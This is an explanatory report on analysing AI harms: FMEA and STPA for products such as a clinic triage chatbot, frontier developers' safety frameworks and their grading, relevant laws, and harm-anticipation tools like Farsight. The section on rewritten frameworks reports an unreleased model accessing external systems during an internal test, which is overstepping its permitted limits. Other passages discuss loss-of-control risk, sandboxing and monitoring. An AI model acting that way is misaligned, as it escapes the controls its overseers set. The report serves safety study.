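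FMEA can also cover what people do around an AI system. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web tool that outlines organs and tumours on a cancer patient's scan and plans the radiation dose. The highest-scoring new failure was staff skipping the manual quality check because they assume the software has already done it. The team scored it 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for detectability, which multiply to 360. The next two failures also concerned responsibility, such as a clinic where nobody is assigned to check the outlines. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets out a similar FMEA for AI that covers noisy training data, changes in the documents a system retrieves, and unclear rules about who handles a reported fault.

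### STPA: harm when nothing breaks

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into disasters such as the Challenger explosion to argue that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because components can interact in dangerous ways. A model's good benchmark scores therefore can't establish that the product around it is safe. Analysts who use STPA look for dangerous interactions in four steps.

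The clinic's team would first name the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is damage to anything a stakeholder values, such as a patient's life, privacy or time. If the team picks a patient's death as the loss, the hazard is that a patient who needs urgent care is waiting and no clinician knows it.

Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram that places each controller above whatever it controls. Managers set the chatbot's rules, and the chatbot assigns each patient to a queue. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. Each controller acts on a process model, which is its representation of what it controls. The chatbot's process model of a patient is a message the patient wrote at one moment.

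The team then takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the action "place the patient in the routine queue", the results might be:

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The chatbot does not take it | A patient with a minor complaint ends up in no queue, and nobody replies |
| The chatbot takes it when it shouldn't | A patient with chest pain joins the routine queue |
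| The chatbot takes it too early or too late | The chatbot chooses a queue before the patient has finished answering its questions |
| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | The patient stays in the routine queue after becoming seriously ill |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. In one scenario for the final row, a man writes to the chatbot at nine in the morning that he has had a mild stomach ache since the night before. He answers its questions accurately and it places him in the routine queue, as a nurse would have done with the same answers. The chatbot tells him that a doctor will reply within two working days. By evening he has a fever and a sharp pain on his right side, but he takes the chatbot's reply to mean that the clinic has considered his case and isn't worried, so he waits. His appendix bursts during the night and he dies before anyone finds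 him, although the doctor replies the next afternoon, within the promised time.

The chatbot sorted the message correctly, the doctor was punctual, and the patient followed the chatbot's instructions, so no component failed. But the chatbot had no way to detect that he had got worse, and he misunderstood how much the clinic knew. An STPA analyst would record the first problem as a missing feedback loop and the second as an incorrect process model, then turn both into requirements. The chatbot must ask waiting patients every few hours whether anything has changed. Its first reply must say that nobody has examined them yet and list the symptoms that should make them call for help.

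An FMEA team examining the sorting step would look for wrong, late and missing decisions, and this decision was right. FMEA therefore tends to miss such harms, though a thoughtful team might still find this one by treating the wait as a separate step and considering how it could go wrong.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes a similar hypothetical scenario for a real Dutch system, still in development, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. An audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy and fairness, but a baby could still die because a doctor misread an alert or trusted it too much.

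### What practitioners thought in 2022

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews, held between June and August 2022, with 30 people at six companies who assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers, and two were engineers. Most worked for large multinationals and lived in North America.

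These practitioners already did something close to harms modelling. They usually started by mapping possible harms, alone or with colleagues, using published research and brainstorming. Engineers ran tests, for example comparing a model's performance across social groups, and some managers reviewed how product teams worked, including their documentation. Participants from four of the six companies described formal ethics reviews. But they had no agreed definition of risk, and the product team's priorities largely determined which problems anyone fixed. One ethics analyst said the work "can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch".

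Participants liked the structure of both methods. A few found FMEA similar to exercises they already ran. Many liked STPA because it starts with stakeholders and what they could lose, and because it considers a model together with the people and other systems around it.

They also saw drawbacks. FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system, and some doubted that anyone could divide a large model into separate functions. They thought the arrows in STPA diagrams oversimplified relations between people and that the method would need more training and more cooperation between teams. Both methods looked hard to apply to a general-purpose model with no settled use. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire new kinds of people and change what they reward.

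These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it with them for about ten. The researchers recruited people whose work they knew and asked them to recommend others, so the group was probably more sympathetic than a typical engineering team would be. The interviews are better evidence of the obstacles than of the benefits, because the participants knew their own companies well but had only just been introduced to the methods. The study doesn't compare the methods with documentation, but these practitioners complained that they lacked structure and time for finding harms, and didn't suggest that looking for them was pointless.

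### Trials on AI systems since then

In their 2023 trial, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to a text-to-image product. They interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated text-to-image models and held workshops with 15 artists. The lead author then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and using the product to plan a video. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. Across the three stages, FMEA identified 47 failure modes and STPA identified 47 unsafe control actions.

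Some of these overlapped. For example, both methods showed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups could find the product less useful. STPA added problems between teams, such as responsible-AI staff sending their filtering requirements too late for the product team to act on. The equal totals are poor evidence about which method finds more, because the same person led all six analyses and could carry ideas from one to another. Rismani and colleagues also describe the lists as illustrative and incomplete.

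Rismani and colleagues (2024) tested STPA on the sepsis alert, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The basic steps carried over, but AI required some changes. A model's abilities can shift when developers retrain it, so existing safeguards may no longer fit. Control can also shift from people to the AI. If a hospital requires doctors to follow the sepsis alert, the alert in effect controls the doctors. The results still depend heavily on the analyst, who can leave social factors out of the diagram. Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts and comparing their lists.

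Researchers have also begun applying STPA to frontier AI, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). But neither the 2023 nor the 2024 trial followed a product after release to see whether the analysis had prevented harm.

### Dropping an idea before building it

A team using FMEA or STPA has usually decided to build the system already. In their interview study, Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Using either method might make the software slightly safer, but could not settle whether anyone should automate that task.

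*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for teams to make before writing any code. The team compares the performance a use requires with the performance it can realistically expect. For instance, moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail, because people can follow the gist despite some errors, but inadequate for court transcripts, where exact wording matters. If a use requires much better performance than the team is likely to achieve, the team should change the idea or drop it.

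Saxena and colleagues developed the approach from 774 cases: 261 in which AI had caused harm, 64 widely used applications, and 449 industry case studies. They excluded deliberate misuse. Five researchers discussed the causes of failure weekly for 12 months, with feedback from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers. They ended up with seven grids, each with three rows and three columns. Three grids support the main decision:

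- Required performance: will the system work well enough to be useful?
- Disparate performance: will it work much worse for some groups, in a use where that matters?
- Cost of errors: will its mistakes be both frequent and severe?

The other four help a team fill in the main ones. They cover data quality, important facts missing from the data, how many errors users expect and tolerate, and how easily people can spot and correct a mistake.

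The clinic's chatbot would do badly on the required performance grid. Sorting emergencies without supervision requires excellent performance, which is unlikely when patients leave out decisive details. A tool that highlighted worrying phrases for a nurse who reads every message anyway could be useful with moderate performance. The team could probably work this out in one meeting and redesign the product before spending weeks on an FMEA.

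To test the grids, Saxena and colleagues applied them to three pairs of existing systems. One pair comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the Family Screening Tool helps staff decide whether to investigate a report of child maltreatment. A mistake could break up a family or leave a child in danger, so the tool needs excellent performance, but it relies on patchy records that reflect past bias. The county's Hello Baby programme uses similar records to offer support to parents of newborns. Parents can decline, and a mistaken offer does little damage, so moderate performance is enough. The other pairs compare automatically published articles with draft language lessons, and fraud detection for public benefits with fraud detection in finance.

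This is a weak test because the researchers knew how the systems had turned out before placing them on the grids. The examples show how to use the approach, but not that it can predict outcomes. A better test would have teams judge ideas whose outcomes they didn't know.

The grids also leave out some harms. Saxena and colleagues say the grids do not cover misuse or unintended privacy violations, and name partner violence as an example. The clinic's team could therefore miss the controlling partner who reads a patient's messages. It could also miss the longer telephone waits, which would happen even if the chatbot never made a mistake.

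### What the extra hours find

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared a healthcare version of FMEA with a structured brainstorm at a London service for patients on blood thinners. They held two workshops on the same day with matched groups of five staff. The FMEA group spent six hours, including lunch, and found 72 risks. The brainstorming group found 61 in two hours, as facilitators went through the same process and asked what would happen if each step went wrong. The FMEA group also scored its risks and picked 42 for further work, which accounts for some of the difference in time.

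Fewer than half the risks on each list appeared on the other. FMEA may find different kinds of risk from a brainstorm, but much of the difference could come from the people in the room. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two teams applied FMEA to the same process and had only a few risks in common. If the choice of people matters that much, a team with six hours might learn more from three short sessions with different people than from one long FMEA. The comparison between FMEA and brainstorming didn't test a completely free-form brainstorm, since both groups worked from a detailed diagram of the clinic's tasks. Without a diagram, a group would probably skip steps that seemed too dull to discuss.

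In radiotherapy, a full failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can take weeks or months, and the necessary experts are hard to bring together, according to *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*. The resulting list of failure modes can still have large gaps. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that one British centre's FMEA had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 recorded incidents.

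STPA can produce more material than a small team can use. One group in the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a form of precisely targeted radiotherapy. It found 132 failure modes with FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions with 472 possible causes using STPA. The fixes that hospital teams recommended also tended to add to the department's workload after the analysis ended.

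A pilot at Google had a better return. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of Google's services and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The estimate is Google's own and was made in hindsight, but even one major outage could easily cost more than the engineers' time.

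Language models may make both methods cheaper. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost, rather than a lack of value, as the barrier to using STPA. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues built free software that uses language models for parts of the analysis, and they report high accuracy on real examples (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025).

For the radiotherapy planner, Nair and colleagues used four language models to suggest 190 possible failures. After removing duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, they kept 79 that two earlier expert analyses had missed. Most were minor, with an average risk priority number of 36 from the experts, and only three exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk. The language models gave the same failures an average of 110, mainly because they rated them as more severe and harder to detect. *AI- and Ontology-Based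 Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) also lists inconsistent scoring as a weakness of language models. Language models seem useful for finding additional failures, but people should still rank them.

For a product like the clinic's chatbot, the most useful approach for the effort is probably to check the idea against the AI Mismatches grids, hold a few short what-if sessions with different groups, and save FMEA or STPA for steps where a mistake could kill someone. If an STPA of the sorting step took the 10 to 12 hours that Rismani and colleagues needed for each of theirs, the clinic could easily find the time. The team would also have to talk to nurses and patients beforehand, because an analyst who didn't know how people behave while they wait would be unlikely to think of the man with the stomach ache.

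## How frontier AI developers model severe risks

The clinic would probably pay to use a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic rather than train its own. That company would have done its own analysis, looking for harms on a much larger scale. Many developers of the most capable models describe this work in a frontier safety framework, a public policy on how the company tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

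*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of those 12 cover only two to four kinds of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. For each risk, the company works out how a model could contribute to a disaster and which abilities it would need, then prepares safeguards for when a model has them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies also tend to set conditions for halting development and to promise tests that draw out everything a model can do.

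### From ransomware to a release decision

OpenAI has published most of the steps for one of these risks, cyber offence. Cyber offence is one of four domains in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The severe risks in the framework include a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

Developers next build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the harm could happen. OpenAI writes such scenarios, but its framework gives no full example. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple one. In it, a criminal group with moderate resources attacks small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, write the malicious software and draft convincing messages. Each of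 these tasks now takes less skill and time, so the group attacks more often, succeeds more often and does more damage.

Analysts can put numbers on a pathway like this. In one method that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the analyst estimates the damage without AI, splits the attack into steps, and uses test results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly loss is $4 million. If AI triples the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the two increases multiply, and the loss rises 4.5-fold to $18 million. The inputs are hard to estimate, because a test of the model might show how persuasive its messages are but not how many criminals will use it.

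OpenAI then sets thresholds for what the model can do. Its framework has three tiers for cyber offence:

- Tier 1: the model offers about as much help as public sources do, or gives useful technical help with known methods of attack.
- Tier 2: the model removes obstacles that stop small groups from expanding their operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
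- Tier 3: the model finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writes working attacks without human help, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack when someone gives it only a goal.

The ransomware group would gain most from a model in Tier 2, because its main limits are skill and time.

Before release, OpenAI tests a model and compares the results with levels it chose in advance. A low score can help rule out a higher tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so the company also uses expert red teams and outside evaluations. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may get more out of it later with better tools. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model had reached a higher tier because it could not rule this out.

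The last step is to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI adds safeguards or does not release the model. If it is, the company writes down its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. The clinic's record of its worst harm similarly listed events that would trigger a new review.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs them before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

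OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026. *Path to Astra* concludes that OpenAI's Astra model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This capability closely matches Tier 3. Reaching the threshold led OpenAI to accept that Astra needed stronger safeguards, although a capability tier does not estimate how much damage the model would do.

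### What each exercise leaves out

None of the six harms on the clinic's list would appear in a frontier developer's risk model. Long telephone waits, and even the death of one patient in the wrong queue, fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The clinic's team would be unlikely to ask whether the model inside its chatbot could help someone build a weapon, and it would not have the expertise to answer.

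This division of labour makes sense because specialists in biology or computer security can judge whether a model gives an attacker useful help, and some of the information they need is secret. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. A product team has no such experts, but it knows who its users are and what happens when the product fails them.

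Relying on specialists also makes the work vulnerable to company reorganisations. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Both exercises can miss some harms. In the ransomware example, AI adds $14 million a year in losses across many businesses, but no single incident comes near $1 billion. A developer focused on catastrophes might give this little attention, and no product team would consider it their responsibility. Manipulation is also a difficult case. OpenAI has no finished tiers for it and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, so much of the analysis would happen once people were already using the model.

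Frontier developers also pay less attention to how people will use a model than to what it can do. Ziosi and colleagues criticise company frameworks for neglecting deployment context, such as which tools a model can access and how another company builds it into a product. The clinic's team would know these details about its own chatbot.

Finally, developers make few commitments to search for risks outside their chosen domains. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies between 0% and 10% on having a process that could reveal new kinds of risk. Product teams using Microsoft's exercise may do better, because it encourages them to add their own categories.

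### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, from the research organisation SaferAI, graded the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), with five steps in between. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the results for consistency.

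The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions of equal weight. They also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Highest company score | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
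| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept, and whether its thresholds and safeguards keep the risk below that level. Combining the companies' best practices in this area yielded a score of only 39%, so copying competitors would still leave large gaps. Good examples already exist in governance, but most companies haven't adopted them.

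The biggest gap in risk analysis was that no company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no maximum acceptable probability for it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, by contrast, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. The frameworks also had no measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

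Stelling and colleagues graded risk models under risk identification. Companies scored well for publishing concrete scenarios or causal pathways, which only Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) did. Meta described, for example, a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network and the abilities a model would need to carry it out. xAI described five concrete steps for using AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues called this the leading practice in the industry because they found no other risk model published in a framework. No company published severity or probability scores for its risk models.

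Two companies used scores that a product team or safety engineer would recognise. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high. NVIDIA multiplied scores for likelihood, severity and "observability", much as engineers multiply three scores in FMEA. Neither company appeared to connect its scores to a causal pathway. Cohere had the clearest process for setting priorities, but its overall score was the lowest of the 12, at 8%.

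These grades measure what companies have promised in writing. A company could do careful analysis in private and score badly, or make impressive promises and break them. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The rankings also depend on which evidence is considered. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating project that considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

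There are also reasons to be cautious about the benchmark. One of its co-authors had led the earlier proposal that supplied the criteria, and SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. The weights depend on the researchers' judgment, so a difference of a few points between companies means little. The finding that no company states an acceptable probability of catastrophe is much more reliable, because anyone can check it against the frameworks.

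### Rewritten frameworks and the move to safety cases

Some of the scores are already out of date. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. OpenAI has changed its approach several times since the assessment.

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and the new document explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties. OpenAI now says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. But the new document doesn't include those estimates or state the highest probability OpenAI would accept, so outsiders still can't check its decisions against a limit.

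In August, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company tightened its controls on network access and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

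OpenAI then turned to safety cases, which other industries use for aircraft and nuclear plants. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Developers usually rely on one of three claims: that the model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI can no longer make the first claim about Astra and serious cyberattacks, so its safety case would have to rely on the other two.

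In a safety case, the developer has to show that its responses to the listed harms together make the system safe enough, and a reviewer can challenge any step of the argument. This is a higher standard than a harms model, which a team can finish by writing a response beside each harm, even if the responses are weak. The developer still needs a good list of harms to begin with, because the argument can leave out a danger that nobody thought of.

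In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The company was still working on a framework to codify these practices. Requiring the documentation during training would make developers analyse risks earlier. This matters because the model that accessed external systems did so in an internal test before release. In November, OpenAI listed safeguards for three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, it contains models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. While staff use a model, OpenAI monitors it closely and tests whether it behaves as intended. After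 release, the company guards against large-scale misuse and misbehaviour.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice, and signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code also calls for risk modelling and asks companies to express their estimates as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or something similar. Companies may use words instead of numbers, so "unlikely" with "high" impact could be enough. They must also set limits on acceptable risk, with a safety margin for test errors and failed safeguards. The code requires monitoring after release and, under certain conditions, outside assessors.

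California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but it could also encourage them to promise less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

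These laws make it harder to separate risk modelling from documentation. OpenAI wrote one document to meet both California's and the EU's requirements. It summarises the company's analysis for the public and also serves as proof of compliance.

### Written analyses and real outcomes

A framework is useful only if the dangers it describes resemble the ones that occur, and if its safeguards work. Evidence on both points is thin. Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks often fail to link a model's capabilities to possible real-world effects. They also cite an OECD study of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes. Other research in the update found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation.

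Ziosi and colleagues trace part of the problem to capability thresholds. Reaching a threshold can show that a model could cause harm, but the amount of harm also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. Two models with the same test score could pose different risks if one were available to anybody and the other only to vetted security researchers. Tests are also much simpler than real life, where goals are vague and several people or AI systems may interact.

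Thresholds can still be a sensible basis for precautions. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Waiting for proof would have been reckless, but if no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented one or whether the models would never have enabled one anyway.

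Many companies also measure "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what already exists. This keeps them from counting help that criminals could already find elsewhere, such as in a library. But the comparison can become misleading as AI improves, because if each company compares its new model with its competitors' latest ones, every release can appear to add little danger while the total keeps growing. According to Stelling and colleagues, both Anthropic and OpenAI had clauses that allowed them to consider competitors' practices when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate.

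Developers could test a risk model before a catastrophe happens by checking its predictions about the steps that lead up to one. If the model predicts that AI will triple the number of ransomware attempts on small businesses, a developer could compare that prediction with police reports, insurance claims and its own records of misuse. If the prediction was wrong, the developer would have reason to revise the risk model long before any single attack caused $1 billion in damage. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the necessary data are patchy, because companies disclose little about how people use their models and most incident reporting is voluntary.

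## Experiments on tools that help people foresee harms

The clinic's team can't check its list of harms against real-world records, because no patient has used the chatbot yet. Researchers testing whether a harms exercise works have therefore mostly studied the lists it produces. They describe an AI product to volunteers, give them some kind of help and a time limit, and look at the harms the volunteers write down.

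Researchers usually count the harms, sort them into categories to measure variety, and ask raters to judge how severe, likely or relevant each one is. All of these measures can mislead. If a tool doubled the clinic's list from six harms to twelve, the additions might include a nurse no longer checking the routine queue because she trusts the chatbot, or all six might be minor annoyances. Counting categories prevents repeated harms from raising the score, but a list can cover every category in a taxonomy and still omit the harm to the patient with chest pain.

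Berman and colleagues, who study how researchers evaluate tools for responsible AI, distinguish usable tools from effective ones. People can understand a usable tool and are willing to work with it, while an effective tool changes how they build AI and, ideally, how that AI affects people. Helping a team list more harms falls somewhere between the two. The clinic's patients will be safer only if the team also ranks the harms sensibly, has the time and authority to change the design, and chooses a change that works. None of the experiments below followed a product to release to see whether it did less harm.

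### Farsight and Microsoft's guide

Farsight is a tool from Google's researchers for people who build AI applications by writing prompts, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (*FARSIGHT*, 2024) first interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts for this purpose. None of the six who lacked expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts. One engineer admitted to using compliance checklists only when forced to. The researchers concluded that help with foreseeing harms had to appear inside the software where people write prompts, so that nobody had to look for it.

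When a user runs a prompt, Farsight converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this embedding with those of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms. A small coloured symbol beside the prompt shows how many of the reports are similar. The count is a rough proxy for risk, since a dangerous product of a completely new kind would resemble none of the reports.

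Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with up to 30 of the related reports. Below the reports, the sidebar lists possible uses of the application, each with a harm that could follow. A language model writes the uses and harms, and labels each use as intended, high-stakes or misuse. The user can then open a third screen with a diagram that starts from a summary of the prompt and branches into uses, then the stakeholders for each use, then the harms to each stakeholder. The model fills in a branch when the user clicks on it. The user can rewrite or delete anything, rate each harm's severity, and add harms in boxes that show hints such as "increased labor?"

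For the clinic's chatbot, one branch might start with a use ("parents describe a baby's fever at night"), lead to a stakeholder ("the parent") and end with a harm ("waits for a reply instead of phoning for help"). Microsoft recommends the same sequence, but here a model proposes each step.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. They compared it with a written guide and with Farsight Lite, a reduced version that has the symbol and the sidebar but not the diagram. The guide was a Google Doc that combined the workflow and questions from Microsoft's harms modelling exercise with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. A conscientious employee could assemble a similar guide from published material. Because the guide combined both sources, the results do not evaluate Microsoft's exercise alone.

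| Task | Product | Help | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email summariser | None | 10 minutes |
| 2 | Classifier for toxic text | Farsight, Farsight Lite or the guide | 25 minutes |
| 3 | Article summariser | None | 10 minutes |
| 4 (28 people) | Mathematics tutor | The guide for people who had used either version of Farsight, and vice versa | 25 minutes |

Wang and colleagues randomly assigned people to six groups of seven, taking into account how long each person could stay. This gave them 14 people for each kind of help in the second task.

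With either version of Farsight, people ended up with about four more harms than they did with the guide, but the total included harms that the language model had written and the participant had only approved. The first and third tasks offer a better comparison because everybody worked alone. People who used Farsight in between listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the third task than in the first. Those who used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who used the guide listed 0.14 fewer.

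Practice can't easily explain the gains, since the guide group had just as much of it and did not improve. Three of the guide's 14 users listed noticeably fewer harms afterwards, which leads Wang and colleagues to suspect that the guide tired people out. However, the researchers tested only whether each group's change differed from zero, not whether the changes differed between groups. The difference between the tools and the guide is large enough that it is probably real, but the experiment gives only a rough idea of its size.

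The extra harms were no more severe or likely than the others, as far as the raters could tell. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of them authors of the paper, rated 989 harms without knowing which tool had produced them. Three people rated each harm, and they hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters gave this harm 1, 4 and 3 out of 4 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity.

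Wang and colleagues take the similar averages as a sign that quality did not fall as quantity rose. That conclusion seems too strong, because ratings this inconsistent could hide a real improvement or decline. If experienced raters can't agree whether a harm is trivial or grave, a product team's scores for severity and likelihood may also depend heavily on who assigns them.

Farsight also changed how people looked for harms, a benefit that counting the harms they found would not measure. At the start, most of them thought about what might go wrong inside the software, such as an inaccurate summary, much as an engineer doing FMEA would. Afterwards, more of them began with a person in a situation, such as a student using the summariser for homework. The guide produced a weaker version of the same shift, and some of its users started paying more attention to under-represented groups.

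The diagram's contribution is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues write that the full tool beat the reduced one on every measure, but the reduced version scored higher in their own figures for unaided listing, 3.00 to 2.42. People who had used the full tool thought more about people who never use the product, and about harms that lead to further harms. The diagram might be worth the extra time for a team that wants those benefits, but probably isn't needed if the team only wants a longer list.

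The usability result was clearer, with participants finding both versions significantly easier to use than the guide. But several complained that Farsight didn't tell them what to do about the harms it listed. One felt anxious and disappointed at being unable to prevent misuse, and another worried that a long list of unsolved problems could use up people's limited "empathy quota". Wang and colleagues later added links to safety resources for people who exported their lists.

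### Filling in a grid of people and errors

Farsight built on AHA! ("Anticipating Harms of AI"), which Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) designed to work from a description of a product that nobody has built yet. AHA! starts with a grid, known in applied ethics as an ethical matrix. Each row is a stakeholder and each column is a way the AI could misbehave. The columns distinguish false positives from false negatives, single errors from repeated ones, and especially bad errors from those of unspecified severity. Some columns also name a harm to look for, such as financial strain.

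For each cell, AHA! generates a short unfinished scenario, or vignette, that puts the reader in the stakeholder's place. In a hiring example, the reader is a qualified applicant whom the system has judged unqualified, and the text ends with "you may be harmed because". Paid online workers and a language model, GPT-3, then complete the sentence. At the clinic, one cell might combine a patient's daughter with an urgent message that the chatbot misses. Someone completing that vignette might write that the daughter blames herself for telling her father to use the website.

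Buçinca and colleagues ran AHA! on five imagined systems, used for hiring, reviewing loan applications, moderating online content, monitoring workplace messages, and diagnosing disease. People and GPT-3 wrote 4,113 completions, and the researchers judged only 7% of them to be nonsense or not a harm. People wrote most of that 7%.

Asking about both kinds of error produced a broader list of harms. In content moderation, vignettes about missed toxic posts drew more harms about demeaning or stereotyping groups, while vignettes about harmless posts wrongly flagged drew more about lost opportunities and resources. The columns separating single from repeated errors, and terrible from unspecified ones, made no detectable difference, possibly because the wording of the vignettes barely changed.

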